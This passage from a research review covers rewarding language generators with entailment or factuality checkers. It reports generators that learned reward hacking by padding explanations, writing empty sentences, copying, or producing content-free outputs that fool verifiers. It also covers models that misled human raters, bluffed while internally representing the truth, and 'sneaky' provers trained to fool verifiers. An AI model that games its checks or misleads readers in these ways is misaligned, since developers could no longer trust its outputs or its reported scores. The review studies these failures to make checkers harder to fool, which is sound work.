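| Preference pairs | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

A word counts as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words from the passages. A sentence counts as empty if the generator wrote it itself and MiniCheck accepts it with only the question as its source, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of the supported sentences that the generator wrote itself.

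When trained with the reward alone, Qwen3.5 shortened its answers to 14 words, and 81 percent of them contained no sentence of its own. Llama 3.1 8B's most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." MiniCheck classified 99.8 percent of Llama's sentences as supported, but only 0.5 percent of the correct short answers appeared in its text, down from 35.2 percent.

These are clear cases of reward hacking, and they can occur even when the checker makes no mistakes. Whether copying alone counts is more debatable. Pham and colleagues note that a developer who wants verbatim quotations can get them with the plain reward. But in this experiment the generator was instructed to give a complete answer in its own words, and after training its answers contained less of what the reader had asked for.

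### What a drift penalty can and cannot prevent

The standard safeguard is the drift penalty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise:

average of r(y) − β × D(π, π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over the trained generator's outputs, which is 0 if the generator hasn't changed. The formula has a known solution, which Pham and colleagues also use. Ideal training would give each output the probability:

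π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a pass-or-fail reward, this amounts to a soft filter. Training multiplies the probability of every passed output by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. In the earlier example of wrong names and false causes, setting β to 0.5 multiplies the ratio of passed to failed outputs by about 7.4, and the error rate falls from 20 to 12.4 percent. A weaker penalty brings the error rate closer to the 11 percent left after filtering, but never below that.

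Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, every output that passes the checker is equally good under the objective. A generator that answers every question about songs with the same empty sentence then scores as well as one that answers them properly. A drift penalty helps prevent this collapse, though it can't make the checker more accurate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) combines a reward of 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in a response, and 0 otherwise, with a drift penalty that preserves the probability of the starting model's correct answers.

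A graded reward also changes how often the generator produces each of the outputs that pass. With the reward that Roit and colleagues used, ideal training would multiply each summary's original probability by p⁹ under the weaker penalty and by p⁴ under the stronger one, before rescaling, where p is the checker's score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to copy a phrase, which scores 0.99, or to paraphrase it, which scores 0.85. Under the weaker penalty, the ideal generator would copy about four times as often as it paraphrased, since (0.99 / 0.85)⁹ is 3.9, even though both versions pass at a threshold of 0.5. Training would also favour an error over sound text if the error scored higher.

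Real training only approximates this solution, but the experiments of Pham and colleagues are broadly consistent with it. The penalty kept Qwen3.5's copying at its original level on ASQA, but refusals more than doubled and more of its sentences were empty. Across five sets of questions, the four-billion-parameter Qwen refused 44 percent of the time, up from 5 percent before training. The two Llama models copied more. A stronger penalty would reduce these side effects, but it would also reduce the gain in reward.

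Training with the penalty made the generators' own sentences more reliable. Gemma-4-31B, a judge that was not used in the training, found errors in 12.5 percent of the sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself, down from 17.9 percent. For the largest Qwen model, the rate fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent. But two LLM judges that compared whole answers preferred the trained generators to the starting models only about 44 percent of the time, counting ties as half. An accurate judge of single sentences would therefore have shown an improvement even though the answers as a whole got slightly worse.

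Some developers leave out the penalty and make the reward stricter. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a 120-billion-parameter judge that gives full marks to a long-form answer only if it sufficiently answers the question without extra details. The judge's task is harder because it has to assess more than whether the answer is supported.

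### Rewarding what support leaves out

Several recent projects add terms to the reward for qualities that a checker ignores. The most informative comparison is by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer open questions without a supplied document, and checked its claims against web search results. The method therefore tests factuality, but the incentives are similar. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is:

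R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. The researchers varied the weights λ and μ and had GPT-4o, which wasn't part of the training, compare the results with the starting model's answers. These are averages over six benchmarks:

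| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

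Surprisingly, the answers came to include more supported claims even when the reward covered only precision. The +1 in the formula probably contributed, because it keeps very short answers from scoring well. One correct claim earns 0.5, while 30 correct claims earn 0.97.

Rewarding detail produced the highest precision, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers to be the worst. The generator had learned to add true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law, all of which a checker would accept. The relevance term largely fixed this problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

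Unsupported claims per answer fell by about half. But Chen and colleagues measured precision with a version of the method that supplied the reward, though with different models, and had no human ratings. Their training verifier was also large, with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the generator. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter judge to reward reasoning that the cited documents supported. Evidence on training with small checkers comes mostly from generators of similar size, such as those in the study by Pham and colleagues, so it is unclear how far these results apply to a small checker and a frontier generator.

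Training against a small checker has caused a similar problem in written reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small reasoning models with HHEM-2.1, a version of Vectara's checker, which scored each sentence of their reasoning against the source. The models learned to write steps that were correct but added no information. The remedy was to penalise accepted sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

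The group led by Pham also changed how training assigns credit within an answer. Under the usual method, every sentence shares the score of the whole answer. Among the sentences this would have affected in samples from the untrained generators, it would have reinforced 72 percent of the copied ones and 59 percent of the empty ones. It would have reinforced 76 percent of the generators' own well-supported sentences, only slightly more than the copied ones.

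Their alternative gives each sentence its own credit. Copied and empty sentences get 0, and so do sentences that MiniCheck scores at 0.5 or below. For any other sentence with a score of p:

credit = 1 + log₂ p

A score of 0.75 gives a sentence 0.58 credit, and a score of 1 gives it full credit of 1. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in a group of the generator's answers to the same question. If any sentence gets credit, those with none fall below the average, so training makes them less likely.

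This worked better than the penalties. Across four generators and five sets of questions, the median reduction in errors among the generators' own sentences was 38 percent, according to the independent Gemma judge. The generators also copied less and wrote more supported sentences of their own. When people did the judging instead, they found 33.2 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's own sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after. They preferred the trained generators' answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the original generators' answers in 12, with the rest tied.

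A quarter of the sentences in that human test were still unsupported. The new reward also made the generators refuse less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer, because it gave credit for supported sentences and never for declining to answer. The starting models had rightly declined many of these questions, and on 181 of them, the trained generators' answers had a win rate of only 32 percent against the original refusals.

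## Can a generator learn to pass the checker while misleading the reader?

In several tasks similar to entailment checking, generators have learned to pass a flawed automatic check while producing worse output. In one disputed study from 2024, people also accepted more wrong answers from a generator after it had this kind of training. No published experiment seems to have used an entailment checker as the reward and then measured whether readers were misled.

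### Three outcomes and the evidence each would need

A generator that passes its checker while making errors could be in any of three situations, and they call for different evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| **Missed errors survive.** Training removes the errors the checker catches and leaves the rest. | The untrained generator already makes the missed errors, and they don't become more common relative to its sound output. |
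| **Missed errors multiply.** Training makes the generator more prone to them. | By a standard independent of the checker, they become more common relative to sound output. |
| **Deliberate deception.** The generator represents what the checker accepts and uses this to pass claims it represents as false. | The generator can tell that the claims are false, and its errors change when it has reason to expect a different checker. |

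The comparison with sound outputs matters because missed errors can become a larger share of all outputs without becoming more common relative to sound ones. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are sound, 40 percent contain errors the checker catches, and 10 percent contain errors it misses. If training eliminates the outputs with caught errors and changes nothing else, those with missed errors rise from 10 to 17 percent of the total (10 out of 60), but there is still one for every five sound outputs.

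None of this evidence would show that readers are misled. For that, researchers also have to measure how often people accept the errors.

### When missed errors survive

The clearest case of errors persisting without becoming more common comes from programming, where the reward is usually based on a set of tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python problems. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred additional tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones counted as a false acceptance.

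The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But false acceptances were already at their long-run level in the first training steps and did not increase over 400 steps or when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. On new problems, the two trained versions scored within 0.2 points of each other. Two other small models gave similar results, and false acceptances became less common in one of them.

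An audit of all 2,821 false acceptances in the main experiment found that about 48 percent were programs with real bugs. The rest came from problems with the tests or could not be confirmed as wrong, so the inflated reward overstates how much bad code the model was rewarded for.

This is reassuring, but the gaps in the tests differ from problem to problem, so no single habit would exploit them all. An entailment checker that tends to accept plausible causes has the same weakness on every document. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, similarly distinguishes random mistakes, which mostly slow learning, from mistakes that the generator can learn to trigger, which lead to stalled progress or collapse.

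Whether a generator finds such a weakness also depends on what it already tends to write. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes models trained on addition problems with a reward that deliberately credited wrong answers containing a certain three-word phrase. When the phrase was "to the result", which the model already used often, the model began to write it at every step. When the phrase was the rarer "Let me verify", the model never picked it up and ended with about the same reward as under a sound verifier. A checker fault that does a lot of harm with one generator may therefore do none with another.

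### When training adds errors

In mathematics, a model has gone from making ordinary mistakes to producing output that no person would accept. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which are automatic graders that supply a reward. Their verifiers compared a model's final answer with a reference answer, a simpler task than checking a summary. A rule-based program judged each answer first. If it rejected the answer, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters checked it again.

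Fine-tuning made the small verifier more accurate on a fixed test. Among answers the program had not accepted, the verifier recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent.

Huang and colleagues then used the fine-tuned verifier to train a generator with seven billion parameters. For about 450 training steps, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. Then the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce certain outputs that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The generator's best average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for one trained with the verifier that had not been fine-tuned.

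A more accurate checker is therefore not necessarily a safer reward. Models wrote the answers in the fixed test before being trained against this verifier, so the test couldn't show how the verifier would handle outputs from such training.

Verifiers also seem easier to exploit when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as the exploited verifier did. Huang and colleagues also tried a three-billion-parameter classifier that returned its verdict directly, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence. This would favour checkers like MiniCheck over those that reason first, although Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of several direct checkers by adding empty phrases.

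Readers would notice an answer with no mathematics in it, but missing parts of an answer are harder to spot. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such omissions can also become more common. They trained a seven-billion-parameter generator to answer medical and science questions. A judge model compared each answer with a list of criteria, such as facts the answer should state, and gave credit for each criterion it judged the answer to meet. A panel of three frontier models not used in training assessed the same answers.

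Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the generator had just begun to receive credit, and counted those that all three panel members considered unmet:

| Judge supplying the reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

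With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. This means the number of wrong credits was growing as well as their share, which could have risen just because the generator had run out of real improvements. The pattern was the same in medicine with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A larger generator did not exploit the judge any sooner or any less.

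The judges made mistakes also seen in entailment checking. In a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In another 17 percent, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, and the mix hardly changed during training. This is consistent with the generator producing more of the flawed answers that the judge already accepted, with no sign of a new strategy aimed at the judge.

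### Measuring faithfulness exactly

All these studies use an imperfect standard, such as extra tests or a stronger model, to decide what counts as an error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute faithfulness exactly.

The task is to explain why an access policy, which is a list of rules, allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. A four-billion-parameter generator receives the policy, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then identifies the features that the explanation cites.

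A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. For example, a simplified policy blocks any message that sends credentials to a public website. If an intern with two earlier violations asks to send such a message, the minimal sufficient reason for blocking it is that it contains credentials and would go to a public website.

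| Features cited | Sufficient? | Precision | Recall | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, destination | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credentials | No | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Credentials, destination, role, violations | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of that reason's features that the explanation cites. The exact score is the F1 of the two, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

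The researchers then made seven faulty verifiers, each with one part of this calculation changed. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. If V is the verifier's score, then for pairs of explanations whose exact scores differ:

Selection error = P(V(worse) > V(better)) + ½ × P(V(worse) = V(better))

A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. If the exact score could only be pass or fail, selection error would equal 1 minus the AUC, so an entailment checker with an AUC of 0.90 would have a selection error of 0.10. The researchers also measured bias, the average amount by which a verifier's score exceeds the exact score.

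The generator trained for 150 steps with each verifier. It started with an exact score of 0.731 on policies not used in training. Where the last column has two figures, there were two training runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Bias | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: are the cited features sufficient? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
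| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only: does the text state the right decision? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random noise: misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| LLM judge identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Outdated policy, with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

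Training on the exact score raised faithfulness to an average of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A developer who saw only the verifier's score would have thought the training had succeeded.

Random noise in the verifier lowered faithfulness about as much. But the noisy verifier's own score ended training at around 0.5 or lower, so a developer would have had reason to investigate.

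The results for the outdated policy show why selection error matters more than the size of a verifier's mistakes. By the end, that verifier scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the generator improved about as much as it did with the exact score. The training method compares each explanation with others for the same request, so a verifier that scores them all too low still rewards the best one.

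Selection error isn't the whole story, because the direction of the bias matters as well. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the final scores:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how far final faithfulness falls below the level reached with the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the explanations received different scores. β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The decision-only verifier did less damage than its selection error would suggest, because every explanation got the same score in 137 of the 150 steps, and the generator learned nothing from those steps.

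The damage to faithfulness was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. In ten further runs with the sufficiency verifier, faithfulness always ended below the level reached with the exact reward, and in seven the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. But the gaps ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The rule is therefore better for ranking verifiers than for predicting how much faithfulness will be lost.

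### Why padding pays

The generator exploited the sufficiency verifier by citing more features. If a set of features is enough to determine a decision, it remains enough when others are added, so citing all ten is always sufficient. A generator that isn't sure which three features matter can guess three and risk missing one, or cite eight and almost certainly include all three.

In one explanation from the end of training, the generator cited eight features, though only three determined the decision. The sufficiency verifier gave the explanation a score of 1.00, while the exact score was 0.55. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a length check would have missed the padding.

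The generator also cited nearly everything when tested on real access policies it had not seen. These padded explanations had the highest combined score of the six versions tested because their recall was 0.965. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), the overall score also hid a loss. Rewarding a medical model only for right answers raised its overall rating from 3.42 to 3.65, although its rating for factual support fell by 0.43.

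The LLM judge did no comparable harm, but it only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a program checked whether they were the right ones. This suggests that a language model can safely identify cited features in such a pipeline. The result comes from only one run and doesn't show that a model can safely judge whether the reasons are good.

### How closely policy explanations resemble entailment

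In both tasks, the verifier compares a text with supplied material, and the text can contain errors that a quick reader would miss. A padded explanation would mislead the intern in the example, who might conclude that the message would have gone through with a cleaner record.

The intern does have two earlier violations, though, so an entailment checker that tests this as a separate claim should accept it. The error is the suggestion that the violations led to the decision. The padding is therefore more like the reordered story of Amy and Mike than like an invented date. If the explanation says "because", a checker that has the policy could in principle reject the claim, but it would have to work out what the policy would have decided about an intern with no violations.

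The usual entailment reward pushes generators in the opposite direction. It measures precision but not coverage, and the generators trained by Pham and colleagues responded by writing less. The sufficiency verifier checks whether enough reasons are present but ignores irrelevant ones, and the generator trained against it gave up relevance. This failure therefore matters most to developers who add a reward for detail or coverage to an entailment score.

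### Did people accept more wrong answers?

The best-known evidence about readers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which used models that are now several generations old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human ratings.

In the first task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came from one of two models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

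The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 computing students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, on problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
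|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. Wrong outputs from models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have been responsible.

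Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original paper's code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the story, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. The generator's copy of the story was cut so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases it did not contain the answer. The generator therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing arguments.

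Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer generator and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they kept the newer generator but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator did not improve, but may not fully explain why its accuracy fell in the original experiment.

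The critique is strong but incomplete, since it covers only one of the three settings and does not repeat the tests with people. The programming result may be sounder, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read long sources, and that many developers cut texts short.

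The critique makes the 2024 result less worrying for entailment checkers. A checker always receives the source, so it can reward a generator for being right, as the corrected reward model apparently could. The original setup is more relevant when the checker can't make use of the source, for instance when the evidence is spread over chunks that it reads separately.

The study also suggests that fooling the checker would fool readers when the checker shares their weaknesses. The simple-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), so training against it exploited weaknesses that people share. The mathematical verifier accepted outputs that any person would reject, so exploiting it misled nobody. Entailment checkers learn from human labels and from examples that people accepted, so they probably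 share some human weaknesses. A checker that reproduced hurried annotators' judgments exactly would be dangerous to use as a reward, because a generator could learn to exploit the annotators' mistakes.

### Does the generator know that its claims are false?

Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Their experiments don't show whether the models represented their answers as wrong. The researchers tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It is nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own models. This could mean that the models did not represent their answers as wrong, or that the detector doesn't work on this kind of error.

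*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the closest evidence of a model stating something false while still representing the truth. Its main task is a small, formal version of entailment. A three-billion-parameter model receives some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. If the statement doesn't follow, the model can say so and list everything that does. A program checks the list, and the model earns a reward of r if it is right and 0 if it isn't. The model can also claim, without proof, that the statement follows, which always earns a smaller reward, b. The paper calls this a bluff.

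If the model's lists are right with probability p, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when:

p × r / b > 1

With p at 0.77 and r at 1, for example, a bluff that earns a reward of 0.9 is the better choice. The rule held up well in seven sets of experiments, which also covered programming and school mathematics. No run that started above 1 ended without the honest answer. Runs that started well below 1 usually collapsed into bluffing, but some that started just below 1 recovered because training also improved the model's lists.

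Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to detect whether a statement follows. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of statement, although their answers no longer did. At its original threshold, however, the classifier now labeled 55 to 98 percent of the false statements as following, so it is less clear that the models "believed" the right answer.

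A model can learn to bluff without knowing how its checker works. Bluffing earned more reward on average, so training reinforced it. The same could happen with an entailment checker that is unreliable on difficult claims. Suppose it passes 90 percent of simple but false explanations and 70 percent of correct but complicated ones. Training would then favour the false explanations, even if the generator had worked out the correct ones.

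Deliberate deception would require more than this, and none of these experiments tested for it. A researcher could tell a trained generator that a different checker, with different weaknesses, will judge its summary. If its errors changed to suit the new checker, it would be using a representation of what the checker accepts; otherwise, habit would be the simpler explanation. Zhang cites experiments in which coding models came closer to deception by rewriting the program that graded them or writing the expected test results into their code. But those models could reach or anticipate the tests, whereas a summariser normally has no access to its checker.

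### What the indirect evidence supports

The work of Roit and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Their entailment reward roughly doubled the share of summaries that people judged to be supported. If their checker passed every supported summary, the unsupported summaries it passed made up about 37 percent of the output before training and 38 percent after, so their number relative to supported summaries fell by about half. However, the raters were looking for errors, and the study didn't measure how many an ordinary reader would have believed. Other studies rely on models to judge whether the output is supported. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, for example, used LLM judges for part of its evaluation.

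The missing measurement could change the conclusion. The share of claims that are false, pass the checker and convince the reader is:

e × m × h

Here e is the share of claims that are false, m is the share of false claims that the checker passes, and h is the share of those passed claims that readers accept. Suppose training halves e from 20 to 10 percent but raises m from 50 to 90 percent. If h stays at 41 percent, the share of all claims that mislead readers falls slightly, from 4.1 to 3.7 percent. If h rises to 65 percent, as in one of the disputed 2024 results, that share grows to 5.9 percent, even though the generator makes half as many errors.

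Existing experiments give reasonable estimates of the first two quantities for some generators, but not of the third when the reward comes from an entailment checker. To measure it, researchers could train one generator on a small checker's score and another on careful human labels, then give readers a limited time with the source and the summaries. The researchers would need to compare how often readers accept errors of similar importance, because readers would also accept more of the errors from a generator that makes only trivial ones.

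Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only a limited conclusion. A generator trained on a weak checker is likely to keep the errors that the checker misses. It may make more of them if a single habit gets past the checker in many documents, the generator already has that habit to some degree, and the reward doesn't penalise it. Readers are most at risk when they would make the same mistakes as the checker, such as accepting a plausible but unsupported cause or overlooking a missing qualification.

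## Can the checker be trained or backed up to keep pace?

Training and backup can only partly help a checker keep pace with a more capable generator. Developers can train the checker on errors written to fool it, send doubtful claims to a stronger model, or add a second checker. Each method has caught more errors in at least some tests, but none reliably catches errors that the checker accepts with confidence. A generator trained against the checker is most likely to keep making these errors.

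### Training the checker against a writer of errors

A fixed set of synthetic errors stops being useful once the checker has learned to catch them, so *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to keep writing harder ones. The checker and generator start as copies of the same small model. The checker first receives training based on RAGTruth's human labels. The researchers prompt the generator to write plausible but wrong answers to HotpotQA questions, given the relevant passages. In each round, they train the generator against the frozen checker, then train the checker on the generator's new answers.

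The checker judges each wrong answer ten times, with some randomness. If it catches the error in a share a of the trials, the generator's reward is:

- 0 if a = 0
- 1 − a otherwise

If the checker has a probability q of catching an error, the expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)¹⁰. This peaks at about 0.70 for errors the checker catches 23 percent of the time and is about 0.09 for errors it catches 1 percent of the time. The rule is reasonable, since an answer the checker never flags may be faithful, but it gives the checker little or no practice on the errors it misses completely.

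The researchers label each example according to how it was made. Every answer that the generator writes for training is labeled unfaithful, so the generator could be rewarded for correct answers that are mislabeled. To prevent this, the researchers reward an answer only if it lacks the known correct answer or contains a name that appears in neither the question nor the passages. Refusals and evasive answers get −1. With these safeguards, nine of ten inspected answers were actually unfaithful. Without the tests for a missing answer or a new name, none were. For faithful examples, the untrained model answers from the passages, and a filter compares its answers with the known ones. The checker gets 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

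The safeguards also narrow the range of errors the checker is trained on. If an answer is correct but adds a false cause, using only names from the passages, it passes neither test and the generator gets no reward for it. The checker therefore isn't trained on errors like the one in the reordered story of Amy and Mike.

Accuracy rose in every round:

| | 7B checker on RAGTruth (F1) | 4B checker on LLM-AggreFact (macro-F1) |
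|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 67.4 | 82.5 |
| Round 1 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| Round 2 | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| Round 3 | 74.3 | – |

On RAGTruth, the share of unfaithful responses that the checker caught rose from 59 to 72 percent, while precision fell by only about two points. GPT-4o scored 74.5 when it reasoned before answering. Human labels helped more than self-play did. The same seven-billion-parameter model, trained on RAGTruth's annotations without written reasoning, scored 78.9 before self-play and 80.5 after one round.

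A control experiment tested whether the generator has to keep changing. With a fixed generator, the smaller checker reached 83.3 in the first round but dropped to 73.6 in the second. Stale examples therefore seem harmful. The benefit of harder examples is less clear, because in the first round the evolving generator raised the checker's score by only half a point more than the fixed one did.

These results don't show that a checker can keep pace with a stronger generator. The two models were the same size, and the RAGTruth responses come from models released in 2023. A better test would be to freeze the finished checker and train a new, stronger generator to get past it.

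### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that kind of test on toy problems. A powerful prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier to answer "yes", even when that is wrong, and the verifier earns its reward by answering correctly.

The best strategies depend on whether the prover or the verifier commits first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to see through its strategy, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. If the verifier commits first, it needs a rule that works even against the most persuasive prover. The researchers prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the right proof can convince the verifier of any true statement and no proof can convince it of a false one.

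In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover indicated where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to deceive it. The verifier's precision stayed at 100 percent, while that of a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover fell to zero. A generator that cites a passage for each claim similarly points the checker to where it should look.

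Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. One prover played two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, wrong solutions that did so. If v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward was:

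- v if v is positive and the solution suits the role
- −v if v is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if v is zero or negative

Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from the starting model and the earlier provers. As the rounds went on, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fourth round. Verifiers a hundredth of its size withstood every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 steps allowed.

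A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. This is encouraging for small checkers, but training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly tuned settings could explain both failures.

They also hired 75 people, gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as with the starting model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more, but people became noticeably worse at judging its work. Training with the small verifier therefore kept solutions easy to check but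 sacrificed some performance.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

It is unclear whether the method would work for grounded text, because it depends on knowing which outputs are wrong. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, but a summary has no single correct answer. The known answers in *Hallucination Self-Play* are a partial substitute, limited to questions with short answers. Developers could also plant errors in summaries, although checkers can do much better on planted errors than on real ones. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where correct labels are hard to get.

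A summary can pass the checker by copying the source or saying little, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem also has to reach the answer. Training a helpful summariser would therefore need a separate reward for coverage.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This preserved accuracy, though the paper leaves tests with people to future work. The same division of work might suit grounded text, with a second model adding citations and spelling out inferences, but I am extrapolating from mathematics.

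### Sending doubtful claims to a stronger checker

Escalation means that a small checker settles the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. Suppose a small checker scores 10,000 claims, of which 500 are unsupported:

| Small checker's score | Supported | Unsupported | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 8,000 | 60 | Accept |
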